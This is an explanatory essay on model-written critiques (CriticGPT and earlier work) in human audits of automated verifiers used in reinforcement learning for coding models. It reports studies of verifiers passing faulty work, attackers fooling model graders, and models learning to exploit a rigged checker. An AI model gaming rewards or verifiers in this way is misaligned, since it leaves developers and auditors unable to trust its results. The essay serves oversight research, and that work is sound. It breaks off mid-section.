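# Model-written critiques in human audits: what they add and how they affect independence

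## Critics, verifiers and human audits

A model-written critique is a language model's account of the faults in a piece of work, usually another model's program, summary or answer, written to show a person judging the work where to look. Critiques can be used in human audits of automated grading. AI developers let programs and models decide which answers count as correct, and some developers then ask people to check a sample of those decisions. People report more faults when they have a critique. But an audit is meant to check the automated system from outside, and a critique is itself automated, so it isn't clear how independent the audit remains once the auditor has read one.

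### A coding model, its verifier and its auditors

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on a large set of programming tasks. The model writes several solutions to each task, and a verifier passes or fails each one. The verifier runs the solution against a set of tests and also gives it to a model grader, a second language model that reads the task and the solution and answers yes or no. A solution has to pass both checks. The verifier passes 600 out of 1,000 solutions. The developer draws 100 of those 600 at random and pays programmers to look for defects that should have made them fail.

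One of the tasks could be the example that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, use to show what a critique looks like. The task asks for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution turned the requested path and the safe directory into absolute paths, then used `startswith()` to test whether one string begins with the other. That test behaves like this:

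```python
"/safedir/report.txt".startswith("/safedir")         # True: allowed, rightly
"/etc/passwd".startswith("/safedir")                 # False: refused, rightly
"/safedir_private/keys.txt".startswith("/safedir")   # True: allowed, wrongly
```

This solution passes tests that try one file inside `/safedir` and one in `/etc`. A model grader may well accept it too, because it has a containment check where the task required one. So the solution ends up among the 600.

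The critic in the example was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) shows the solution and highlights the line CriticGPT chose, which calls `startswith()`. The attached comment says the check is insecure and could be bypassed with a similarly named directory or a symlink (a file-system entry that points to another file or directory). CriticGPT recommends `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths directory by directory instead of character by character.

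An auditor can confirm the fault in a minute by trying `/safedir_private`. The critic's suggested repair, `commonpath`, is only a partial fix. It catches the similarly named directory, but the solution's absolute paths still don't resolve symlinks, so a link inside `/safedir` that points outside it would get through. A pass-or-fail audit depends only on whether the solution is faulty, and the critic was right about that.

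Critiques in this format usually contain several comments, each attached to a quoted part of the work. CriticGPT's standard setting produced about four comments per critique. The format suits faults confined to one place, but a fault spread over many lines or files may have no single line to quote. McAleese and colleagues worked with short pieces of code and did not study such faults.

The terms, with the running case filled in (say 15 of the 100 sampled solutions are faulty, with one fault each):

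| Term | Meaning | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The automated check that passes or fails a piece of work | The tests plus the model grader |
| Fault | A real defect that should have made the work fail | The function opens `/safedir_private/keys.txt` |
| False pass | Faulty work that the verifier accepted | The `startswith()` solution |
| Critic | A model that writes claims about what is wrong with a piece of work, for a person to read | A model like CriticGPT, run on the 100 sampled solutions |
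| Critique | The critic's text, made of one or more claims, each usually tied to a place in the work | The quoted line and the comment on symlinks and similar names |
| Auditor | A person who re-checks work the verifier has judged | One of the programmers reading the sample |
| Recall | The share of real faults that a checker finds | An auditor finds 10 of the 15 faults: 67% |
| Precision | The share of a checker's claims that are correct | The critic makes 40 claims and 24 are right: 60% |

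Recall and precision apply to people and to models alike.

### Why false passes matter in training

If the verifier only produced a score for a report, a false pass would make the score a little too high. In training it does more than that, because the verdict is the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, set out the usual arrangement, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of $G$ solutions to the same task and the verifier gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The most common algorithm, GRPO, then scores each solution against its group:

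$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards (the full formula adds a small constant to $s$ to prevent division by zero). Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the file-path task and the verifier accepts four: three correct solutions and the faulty one that uses `startswith()`. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every accepted solution scores +1 and every rejected one scores −1. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely, so it reinforces the faulty solution as much as each correct one.

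Both tests and model graders let faulty work through. Among the results Gupta and Joshi collect, an automated attacker that kept revising its attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Model graders tend to accept work, and attackers have got some to approve an answer consisting of a single colon.

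The harm depends heavily on the kind of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment, a model reached 72% on a set of maths problems when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 76% with clean rewards. The dangerous errors are those the model can learn to produce at will. When experimenters rigged a checker to accept any answer containing the word "python", the model ended up really solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

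That checker was artificial, and ordinary weak tests appear to do less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on the same tasks twice, once with the roughly three tests per task that a public benchmark supplies and once with about a hundred. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on held-out tasks the two versions of the main model ended only 0.2 points apart. Zhang limits the claim to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps, so the result doesn't rule out harm at larger scale. The study also matters for audits because adding tests did not settle which programs were faulty. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs in the main model's runs that the stricter tests would have rejected, only about 48% were wrong under rules that people had adjudicated.

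Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot, in general, detect the problem from the training logs without an audit. Let $p$ be the share of solutions the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted solutions that are faulty. Average reward is $p$, while the share of solutions that are both accepted and correct is $p(1-q)$. If training moves $p$ from 50% to 60% and $q$ from 10% to 30%, the logs show the rise in reward but not the fall in correct work from 45% to 42%.

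The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier. In one, every accepted solution is correct, and in the other some are faulty. Training consults only the verifier, so it produces the same record with the same probabilities in both worlds, and a monitor that reads only the record can't tell them apart, however much is logged. Telling them apart requires an outside check of whether accepted solutions are correct, which Moya and colleagues call an audit. They also show how to use audit labels to correct the training. Their mathematics assumes that audits are always right, but a programmer with an hour to spend can misjudge a solution. Critiques are meant to improve that judgement.

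### What an audit is for

Developers audit verifiers partly to find and repair faults. Having seen the `startswith()` solution, the developer can add a test with a similarly named directory and stop rewarding solutions like it. Developers also use audits to estimate how often the verifier is wrong, so that people know how far to trust its passes.

Auditors need to state which rate they are estimating. An auditor who reads 100 random passes and finds 10 faulty would estimate $q$, the share of passes that are false, at 10%, or 60 of the 600. If the auditor's recall is two thirds, they have missed five, and the real figure is nearer 15%, or 90. Gupta and Joshi use "false-positive rate" for a different quantity, the share of faulty solutions that pass, which also depends on the rejected solutions. If all 400 rejections were right, there were 490 faulty solutions in total and the verifier passed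 90 of them, or 18%.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports an audit of the estimating kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 model-written patches as if deciding whether to accept them. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR found that roughly half of the patches that had passed the automated tests would not have been merged. The adjustment was based on human patches that had been merged years before, of which the maintainers accepted only 68%. Half is too high an estimate of false passes in the sense used here, because the maintainers rejected some patches for poor style. METR had them record their reasons, so these rejections can be separated from those of patches that failed to fix the issue or broke other code.

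*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and five engineers then reviewed each of those. They judged 249 broken (34% of the benchmark), while a parallel review by AI agents under a researcher's supervision found 200. Some tests were so strict that they failed correct solutions, while others covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers chose weak coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. None of these counts include broken tasks that the filter missed.

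### Where critique assistance came from

Giving human judges a model's help predates verifiers of this kind. The idea comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of how to give a model useful feedback on work that people find hard to evaluate. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, credit the problem to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. Several proposals followed in 2018. In debate, two models argue against each other in front of a human judge. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling both use models trained on easier tasks to help people with harder ones. Saunders and colleagues tried written critiques, which they called a simple form of assistance, on summaries of stories and articles. McAleese and colleagues later applied the method to code. Google DeepMind calls the same programme amplified oversight,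 and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists critics and debate among its techniques.

All of this assumes, as Saunders and colleagues write, that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs." The file-path example fits this assumption. Many competent programmers would miss the problem with `startswith()`, but nearly all of them would agree it was wrong once somebody typed in `/safedir_private`. The assumption covers only faults that the critic mentions.

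Both OpenAI projects were meant to improve the human ratings used as a training signal for models, and anything that makes those ratings more accurate is welcome. An auditor, however, tests a signal that some other system produces, so help that suits a rater may not suit an auditor as well.

### Why auditors want the help now

Part of the reason is that the remaining faults are harder to see. OpenAI said it built CriticGPT because ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler as the model grew more accurate, and trainers had more trouble spotting them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, says that models already produce outputs that are hard to understand for people who lack expertise or time, and sometimes for experts too.

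Human audits also take time. Contractors in the CriticGPT work took a median of about fifty minutes to review one short piece of code. At that pace, reading all 600 passes in the running case would take about 500 hours.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how developers staff audits of training verifiers, but figures exist for ordinary code review, which is under similar pressure. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, counted in merged pull requests (a pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues normally review before it is merged). Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers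 grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer about doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The share of pull requests approved without a comment stayed at around half. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses many defects. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on what its engineers could spend on the tools.

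Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that did occur. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller difference in open-source repositories for AI research. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had a formal human review throughout the period. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 points lower, and the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The rate fell steeply among accounts that the paper calls fleet operators, to below 30%, or to about 40% in a fixed panel of active repositories.

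Developers already use AI review to decide where to spend their attention, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). In its survey, those who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with review volume, and developers worried about relying on it too much.

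## How critiques raise the number of faults people find

With a critique, an auditor can skip most of the search for faults. For the `startswith()` solution, the auditor has only one line to read and one claim to test, whereas an auditor without a critique has no clear point at which to stop looking.

Critics also read material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several remarked that the AI had read the authors' code, and one thought no human reviewer would have opened it to find the problem the AI reported.

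The effect on an auditor's recall has two parts. Let $c$ be the share of faults that the critic names, $v$ the share of those that the auditor accepts as real, and $u$ the share of the unnamed faults that the auditor still finds. If the auditor working alone would have found a share $r$ of either group, the critique changes recall by

$$c(v - r) + (1 - c)(u - r)$$

In the running case, the auditor alone finds 10 of the 15 faults. Suppose the critic names 12 of them and, after reading the critique, the auditor confirms 11 of those 12 but finds only one of the other three. Recall rises from 67% to 80%. The auditor finds three more of the named faults, which adds 20 points, but one fewer of the rest, which subtracts about 7.

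The first part is large only if people working alone would have missed the faults the critic names but recognise them once it points them out. A critic that mostly names obvious faults adds little, because $r$ is already high for those. The second part is negative when people search less carefully where the critic names no faults.

### Faults that are hard to confirm

A claim is harder to confirm when it depends on knowledge the auditor lacks. One sample in the CriticGPT paper is a short encryption program that imports a package named `Crypto`. CriticGPT commented that this name risks a collision with an outdated and insecure library. A programmer who doesn't know Python's cryptography packages can't check that by reading the code. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this program is spurious, but don't say which. They also found that their contractors sometimes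 missed faults partly because they didn't know particular Python libraries. A critic can supply the missing fact, but the auditor then has to look it up or take it on trust.

A claim that something is missing can be as hard to confirm as to make. One of the scientists who judged the AI reviews thought the AI was probably right that a check had been omitted, but hadn't read all of the code and so couldn't rule out that the check happened elsewhere. Another scientist used a second AI, the coding agent Claude Code, to check claims about one paper's code.

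Faults spread over many lines or files cause similar trouble. If the defect lies in how four functions interact, the auditor has to understand all four before the critique makes sense, which is most of the work of finding the defect. OpenAI concedes that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to evaluate a sufficiently complex answer.

Some questions may have no easier sub-question. Saunders and colleagues give the example of an answer about how to solve climate change. Judging it may require judging economic claims, which may depend on predictions about climate change.

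### The first experiment, on summaries

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether critiques would help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. They fine-tuned a single language model on demonstrations by paid labellers, both to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and a correct critique points out that the setting is a video game (the king is "Minecraft Steve").

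Labellers in the experiment were given long passages and asked to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could, with no time limit. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one by a person doing the task honestly, and one by the same person with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six labellers worked on each question, so that each summary had one labeller with model-written critiques and one without. Labellers with this help saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each was. They could click a button to copy a critique into their answer and then edit it.

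Labellers with help from the model submitted about 50% more critiques than unaided labellers. They took most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3% of those. They took about as many as unaided labellers wrote in total, which implies that they wrote only around half as many of their own. Some of that drop must be overlap, since labellers had no reason to write out a flaw that was already on the list.

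An earlier trial suggests that the number of suggestions mattered a good deal. Labellers submitted an average of 0.74 critiques with no help, 1.06 with four suggestions and 1.31 with eight. They spent about six minutes on the task in all three cases. Help didn't save time in the main experiment either, where each additional critique was associated with about one more minute of work.

Labellers may have accepted wrong suggestions, so a longer list of critiques isn't necessarily better. The deliberately misleading summaries help with this problem. Their writers had recorded the flaw they planted, so Saunders and colleagues could ask them whether other labellers had found it and whether the other critiques were valid.

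| Measure | Without help | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries that drew at least one critique | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The planted flaws are the best evidence in the experiment because they are known faults that somebody tried to hide. Each of the two detection rates has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference between them is about two and a half times its own standard error. That is reasonable evidence of a real effect, but not a precise measure of its size. The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed, so the longer lists contained more valid critiques. However, critiques that labellers marked as minor increased the most,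 and major and critical ones increased by less.

The task was also fairly easy. Labellers needed at most about ten minutes per summary, and the model had learned to criticise from the same pool of people it was now helping. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make their labellers more careful. Much of the gain probably came from flaws the labellers could have found themselves by looking longer. That is encouraging for auditors short of time, but it is weaker evidence that critiques help auditors find faults beyond their competence.

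Saunders and colleagues had first asked labellers which of two answers was better, using the combined judgement of five unaided people as the truth. Critiques written by people improved labellers' accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Critiques written by the model gave a small improvement that was within the noise. The researchers dropped this version of the experiment because it needed too much labelling. So the early evidence that a model's help leads people to list more flaws is stronger than the evidence that it helps them judge answers more accurately.

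### CriticGPT's training and tests

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Most of their training data came from what they call tampering, in which contractors edited a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review. The researchers gave the contractors access to a critic and asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This check wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

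Each contractor then ranked their own description of the bug alongside three model-written critiques of the altered code. A reward model trained on these rankings predicts how highly a person would rate a critique, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that received high scores from this model. The standard version of CriticGPT also searches among many candidate critiques and outputs one.

Raters knew where the planted bugs were, so they could tell at once whether a critique had caught them. They agreed with each other less often on unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code did much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

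The researchers tested the finished critic on two kinds of fault:

- Inserted bugs came from tampering. They were harder for people to find and more severe on average, but they were not mistakes that a model had made.
- Detected bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from cases in which an earlier rater had given the code a low score and explained a clear problem.

For comparison, reviewers from the same pool of contractors wrote critiques without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each item. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Other contractors then read four critiques of the same code, without knowing who or what had written them, and scored each on whether it caught the known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and how good it was overall.

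CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On the detected bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to the reviewer's in 63% of comparisons. The preference was perhaps weaker because people had already found every bug in that set.

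McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why the reviewers did worse. They thought the main reason was that unaided reviewers made fewer comments, followed by missing knowledge of libraries and then the difficulty of some bugs. If they are right about that order, the critic does better partly because it writes more comments, and a developer might get some of the same benefit from unaided reviewers by requiring longer reviews or paying for each confirmed fault. McAleese and colleagues report no group of unaided reviewers who had to write as many comments as the critic, so their results can't show how large that benefit would be.

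### What reviewers did with the critic's comments

The comparison that matters for an audit is between people who have a critique and people who don't, but the figures so far compare people with models. To compare reviewers with and without critiques, McAleese and colleagues pre-filled the reviewer's form with CriticGPT's comments. Reviewers could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited the wording or added their own.

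Raters judged the assisted reviewers' critiques substantially more comprehensive than those of unaided reviewers, meaning that the assisted critiques missed clear and severe problems less often. Raters preferred the assisted critique overall in 60.4% of comparisons, with a 69% interval of 58.0% to 62.8%. The more usual 95% interval would be about 56% to 65%, which still excludes 50%, the rate that would mean no preference.

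OpenAI announced that people with CriticGPT outperform those without help "60% of the time". This figure is how often raters preferred the assisted critique to the unassisted one, and they were instructed to reward concision and the absence of nitpicks as well as correct findings. It doesn't measure a gain in accuracy or the number of extra faults that an assisted reviewer finds.

The assisted reviewers were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. They mostly removed claims, and their critiques contained fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT's own. In the formula, nearly all of their recall came from $cv$, the faults that the critic named and the reviewer accepted, and very little came from $(1-c)u$, the faults that the critic missed and the reviewer found. Auditors working in the same way would find roughly the faults their critic finds, minus any they wrongly delete.

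The tests of assisted reviewers used the detected bugs, all of which some human rater had already noticed. This limits how well the results apply to auditing a verifier's passes, because the auditor is looking for faults that nobody has caught yet, and some will be harder to find than any in that set. The inserted bugs are closer in difficulty to these uncaught faults, but the published comparison on them is between the critic and unaided people and doesn't include assisted reviewers.

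McAleese and colleagues also tested critiques on harder code. They took difficult programming-competition problems and used the problems' test suites to find one solution that passed and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code, and a critique of each solution gave them no significant advantage. The researchers suspect this was because they had drawn many samples from ChatGPT to get solutions that were hard to tell apart, but only one critique per solution. A single critique rarely caught the remaining bug, which means $c$ was low. The critic was also an early version without the search step, so a better one might have helped more.

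This is the only part of the study that scored people's verdicts against an outside standard, and an audit needs a pass-or-fail verdict. Its result matches what Saunders and colleagues found when they asked for comparisons. Both are weak tests of a modern critic, but they give reason not to assume that longer lists of faults always produce more accurate verdicts.

### The re-check of "flawless" answers

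Another result in the CriticGPT paper looks most like an audit, because it concerns answers that had already passed a check. ChatGPT's training data included many answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without its search step, on a large subset of these answers, most of which were not code. Whenever the critique identified a problem, they asked people to review the answer with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

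The 24% figure covers only answers that the critic had flagged, whereas the replication's 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic is any good, the answers it flags contain more faults than the rest, so reviewers would mark down more of them even without seeing the critique. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that critiques made people four times better at finding faults.

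The smaller the share $f$ of "flawless" answers that the critic flagged, the more of the gap this selection could explain. Unaided contractors marked down 6% of all such answers, so they would have marked down at most $0.06/f$ of the flagged group, even if it contained every answer they marked down. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, that limit is 24%, and selection alone could account for the entire gap. If it flagged 60%, the limit is 10%, and at least 14 points must have come from reading the critique. The paper doesn't report $f$, but it does report that problems were more common when the reward model scored the critique highly, so the critic's output carries some information about which answers deserve another look.

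Detection and persuasion together account for whatever selection doesn't explain. Some reviewers will have seen a real fault they would otherwise have missed, while others will have agreed with a plausible argument against a sound answer. The 24% figure includes both because it relies on the judgement of reviewers who had just read the critique. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a spurious claim.

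There is good evidence that model suggestions can influence people's judgements in general. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled text, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels. Workers who saw the suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident, and the distribution of their labels shifted towards the model's. The model also scored much higher when graded against these labels than against labels from unaided workers. The tasks were subjective, whereas whether a program opens a forbidden file is a matter of fact, so suggestions probably influence code auditors less. They are still likely to have some influence when an auditor can't test a claim.

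An experiment could separate the three effects. Researchers would take only the answers that the critic flagged and show the critique to a random half of the reviewers, which would remove selection. Experts would then decide which of the marked-down answers were faulty, to distinguish detection from persuasion.

Selection by itself helps developers find faults to repair with less reviewing. If the critic did flag a quarter of the answers, reviewing only those would have produced as many low ratings as an unaided second review of every answer (24% of a quarter is 6%). But the flagged answers aren't a random sample, so reviewing only those doesn't help a developer estimate how many passes are false.

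### Evidence since CriticGPT

The critics in these experiments are now old, and a current model would surely name more faults. That doesn't mean people would find more as a result, and there appears to be no controlled study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how many faults people find in code with and without a current critic. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests recent code-review agents on bug detection, still bases its warning about over-trust on an experiment published in 2024.

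That experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), comes closest to the missing study, and its results are less favourable than OpenAI's. Expert developers reviewed code either on their own or starting from a language model's review. Those who started from the model's review found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident.

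The two sets of results may be compatible. If experts already find most serious faults unaided and tend to leave only minor issues unmentioned, $r$ is high for the serious faults and a critique has little to add there. OpenAI's reviewers missed many serious faults, so they had more to gain. Minor critiques also increased most in the summary experiment, which is consistent with this explanation. Only serious faults change an audit's verdict, so a developer with expert auditors should probably expect a smaller benefit than the CriticGPT results suggest.

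Two human studies from 2025 used other tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether people judge a model's answers better with structured help than by simply consulting the model. The structured help gave no overall advantage in either of its two studies, even though the second recruited more committed participants and allowed unrestricted internet search. The baseline group also had the model's help, and the model was already accurate, so the result bears more on how to help people than on whether to help them.

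*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a small gain. On maths questions from China's college entrance exam, people were right 53.12% of the time when they assessed a model's answer and 56.25% when they assessed the model's critique of an answer. These percentages match 68 and 72 correct out of 128, which would make the gain four questions. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, was small and is now dated.

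Most of the recent evidence on code comes from workplaces, where researchers can count comments but rarely know how many faults there were to find. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied a GPT-4 review tool at the appliance maker Beko. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, meaning they had carried out the suggestion, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% from human reviewers. The two studies counted different kinds of comment under different rules (Beko required developers to give every comment a status), so comparing their figures can't show whether the tools got worse. Neither study compares the faults that reviewers found with and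 without the tool.

Developers seem to like the help. At a Swedish software firm, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, found that developers generally preferred starting a review with the model's comments to asking for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025), one of the CriticGPT researchers, says that OpenAI now runs a successor to CriticGPT on all of its internal pull requests. More than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. The newer reviewer works much better when it can read the whole repository than when it sees only the changed lines, which should help with faults that span several files. But developers may react well to a comment about a fault they would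 have found anyway, so these reactions don't measure how many more faults the reviewer helps people find.

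## False claims of faults and what they cost the auditor

An auditor has to sort a critique's claims before using them, because some will be wrong or irrelevant. A spurious claim describes a fault that doesn't exist. A nitpick is true but too minor to affect the verdict. A critic can also point to a real fault but give the wrong reason for it. The `startswith()` solution can illustrate all three.

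Suppose the critic claims that a user could escape from `/safedir` by putting `..` in the path, which means "go up one directory". The solution converts the path to absolute form before it checks anything, and this step resolves the `..`:

```python
os.path.abspath("/safedir/../etc/passwd")   # "/etc/passwd", which the check refuses
```

The claim is false, but it sounds right because plenty of file-handling code does have this bug. An auditor has to run the line or know what `abspath()` does to reject it.

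For a nitpick there is a real case. CriticGPT's critique of this solution also objected to the way it reports unexpected errors:

```python
except Exception as e:
    print(f"An error occurred: {e}")
```

According to the comment, the message could expose sensitive details. That might be true on a public server, but the task was only to write a function that opens some files and refuses others, so the comment is no reason to fail code that would otherwise pass. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstated the severity of the other issues it raised in this code.

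Now suppose the critic quotes the `startswith()` line and says the check is insecure because it ignores the difference between capital and small letters:

```python
"/SAFEDIR/keys.txt".startswith("/safedir")   # False: refused, so the reason is wrong
```

The line is faulty, but for a different reason than the one given. An auditor who tests only the given reason will see the function reject the file, and may then dismiss the claim and miss the false pass. If the auditor instead accepts the claim without testing it, the verdict will be right, but the developer may then add a test for capital letters, which the faulty solution would pass.

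Raters in the CriticGPT study recorded whether a critique contained at least one nitpick and, separately, at least one "fake problem". The rating form had no question about wrong explanations, so it isn't clear how raters scored them.

Precision as usually defined counts nitpicks as correct, since they are true. In the running example, the critic makes 40 claims and 24 are correct, but they identify only 12 of the faults. The other 12 correct claims must be nitpicks or repeats. Only 30% of the claims help the auditor reach a verdict, half the stated precision of 60%.

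### Why longer critiques contain more of both

McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that a critique with more claims was more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to include a spurious claim or a nitpick. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones.

A critic that makes more claims can look worse when auditors report whether a critique contains "at least one" fake problem, even if its claims are no less accurate. If each claim has probability $p$ of being right, independently of the others, a critique with $n$ claims contains at least one wrong claim with probability $1 - p^n$. At 80% precision, that probability is 20% for one claim, 59% for four and 83% for eight.

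But the extra claims probably are less accurate. A critic that can tell its strong claims from its weak ones will make the strong ones first, so each addition is more doubtful than the last. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of any ranked list:

| Claims in the critique | Chance that the latest claim is right | Precision of the whole critique | Expected number of correct claims |
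|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 42% | 2.1 |

The fifth claim is nearly always wrong, yet the critique's average precision still looks respectable at 42%. A developer deciding how long critiques should be needs to know the precision of the last claim added, but published studies usually report only the average.

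### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT cautious. Its claims were more often right than ChatGPT's, but it made fewer of them, and on ChatGPT's own mistakes it could miss more than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues wanted to adjust the length of critiques without retraining the critic each time. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, does this while the critic is running:

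1. The program opens a quotation on the critic's behalf by adding the characters that begin every quotation in its format. The critic then has to copy out part of the solution and comment on it. The program samples four such continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the marker that ends each of these two critiques, opens another quotation, and samples four continuations of each. (If the critique ended with a paragraph that quoted nothing, the program deletes that paragraph first.)
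4. It keeps the best two again and carries on until it has completed four rounds. The opening round yields four candidates and the other three yield eight each, which makes 28.
5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

The length modifier $\lambda$ sets how much each comment adds to a critique's total score. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with four comments has a reward score of 0.7. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the shorter critique scores higher, with a total of 1.2 against 1.1, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ the longer one does, with 1.5 against 1.4. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages, and made the setting that averaged four their standard.

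Settings that produced longer critiques led to fewer missed serious problems but more spurious claims. The researchers don't know which setting helps raters most, because they considered it too expensive to collect human ratings and train a separate model for each one. They also ran the search on ChatGPT's critiques, which became more comprehensive but never very precise.

Every candidate in the search begins with a forced quotation, so the search can't return an empty critique, even for a perfect solution. This does little harm on code with known bugs, which is where McAleese and colleagues tested it. But most solutions in a sample of solutions that passed are sound, so a critic for audits needs to be able to return an empty critique.

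The reward model predicts what raters will think of a critique, so it could also favour the wrong kind of claim. McAleese and colleagues point out that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims. If raters tended to believe them, the search would select for spurious claims that are hard to refute. The paper doesn't test for this.

People who review a model's critique remove some of its false claims but not all. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments made fewer spurious claims and nitpicks than CriticGPT, but more than unaided reviewers, even though they could run the code. Unaided reviewers made far fewer than any model. For a given level of comprehensiveness, assisted reviewers made fewer such claims than CriticGPT did at any setting of the search parameter $\lambda$, so human review filters them out better than adjusting $\lambda$ does. The exact gaps are somewhat uncertain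 because raters agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique had named a known bug.

### What a finding is worth

OpenAI trained its later code reviewer to raise a finding only when the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost. Trębacz set out the calculation in December 2025. Write $p$ for the probability that a claim is correct, $S$ for the cost a true finding saves, $V$ for the cost of checking and $F$ for the extra cost of a false alarm, such as time spent on an unnecessary repair. The quantity to maximise is then

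$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

The reader pays $V$ on every claim, right or wrong. A claim is worth showing when the total is at least zero, that is, when

$$p \ge \frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

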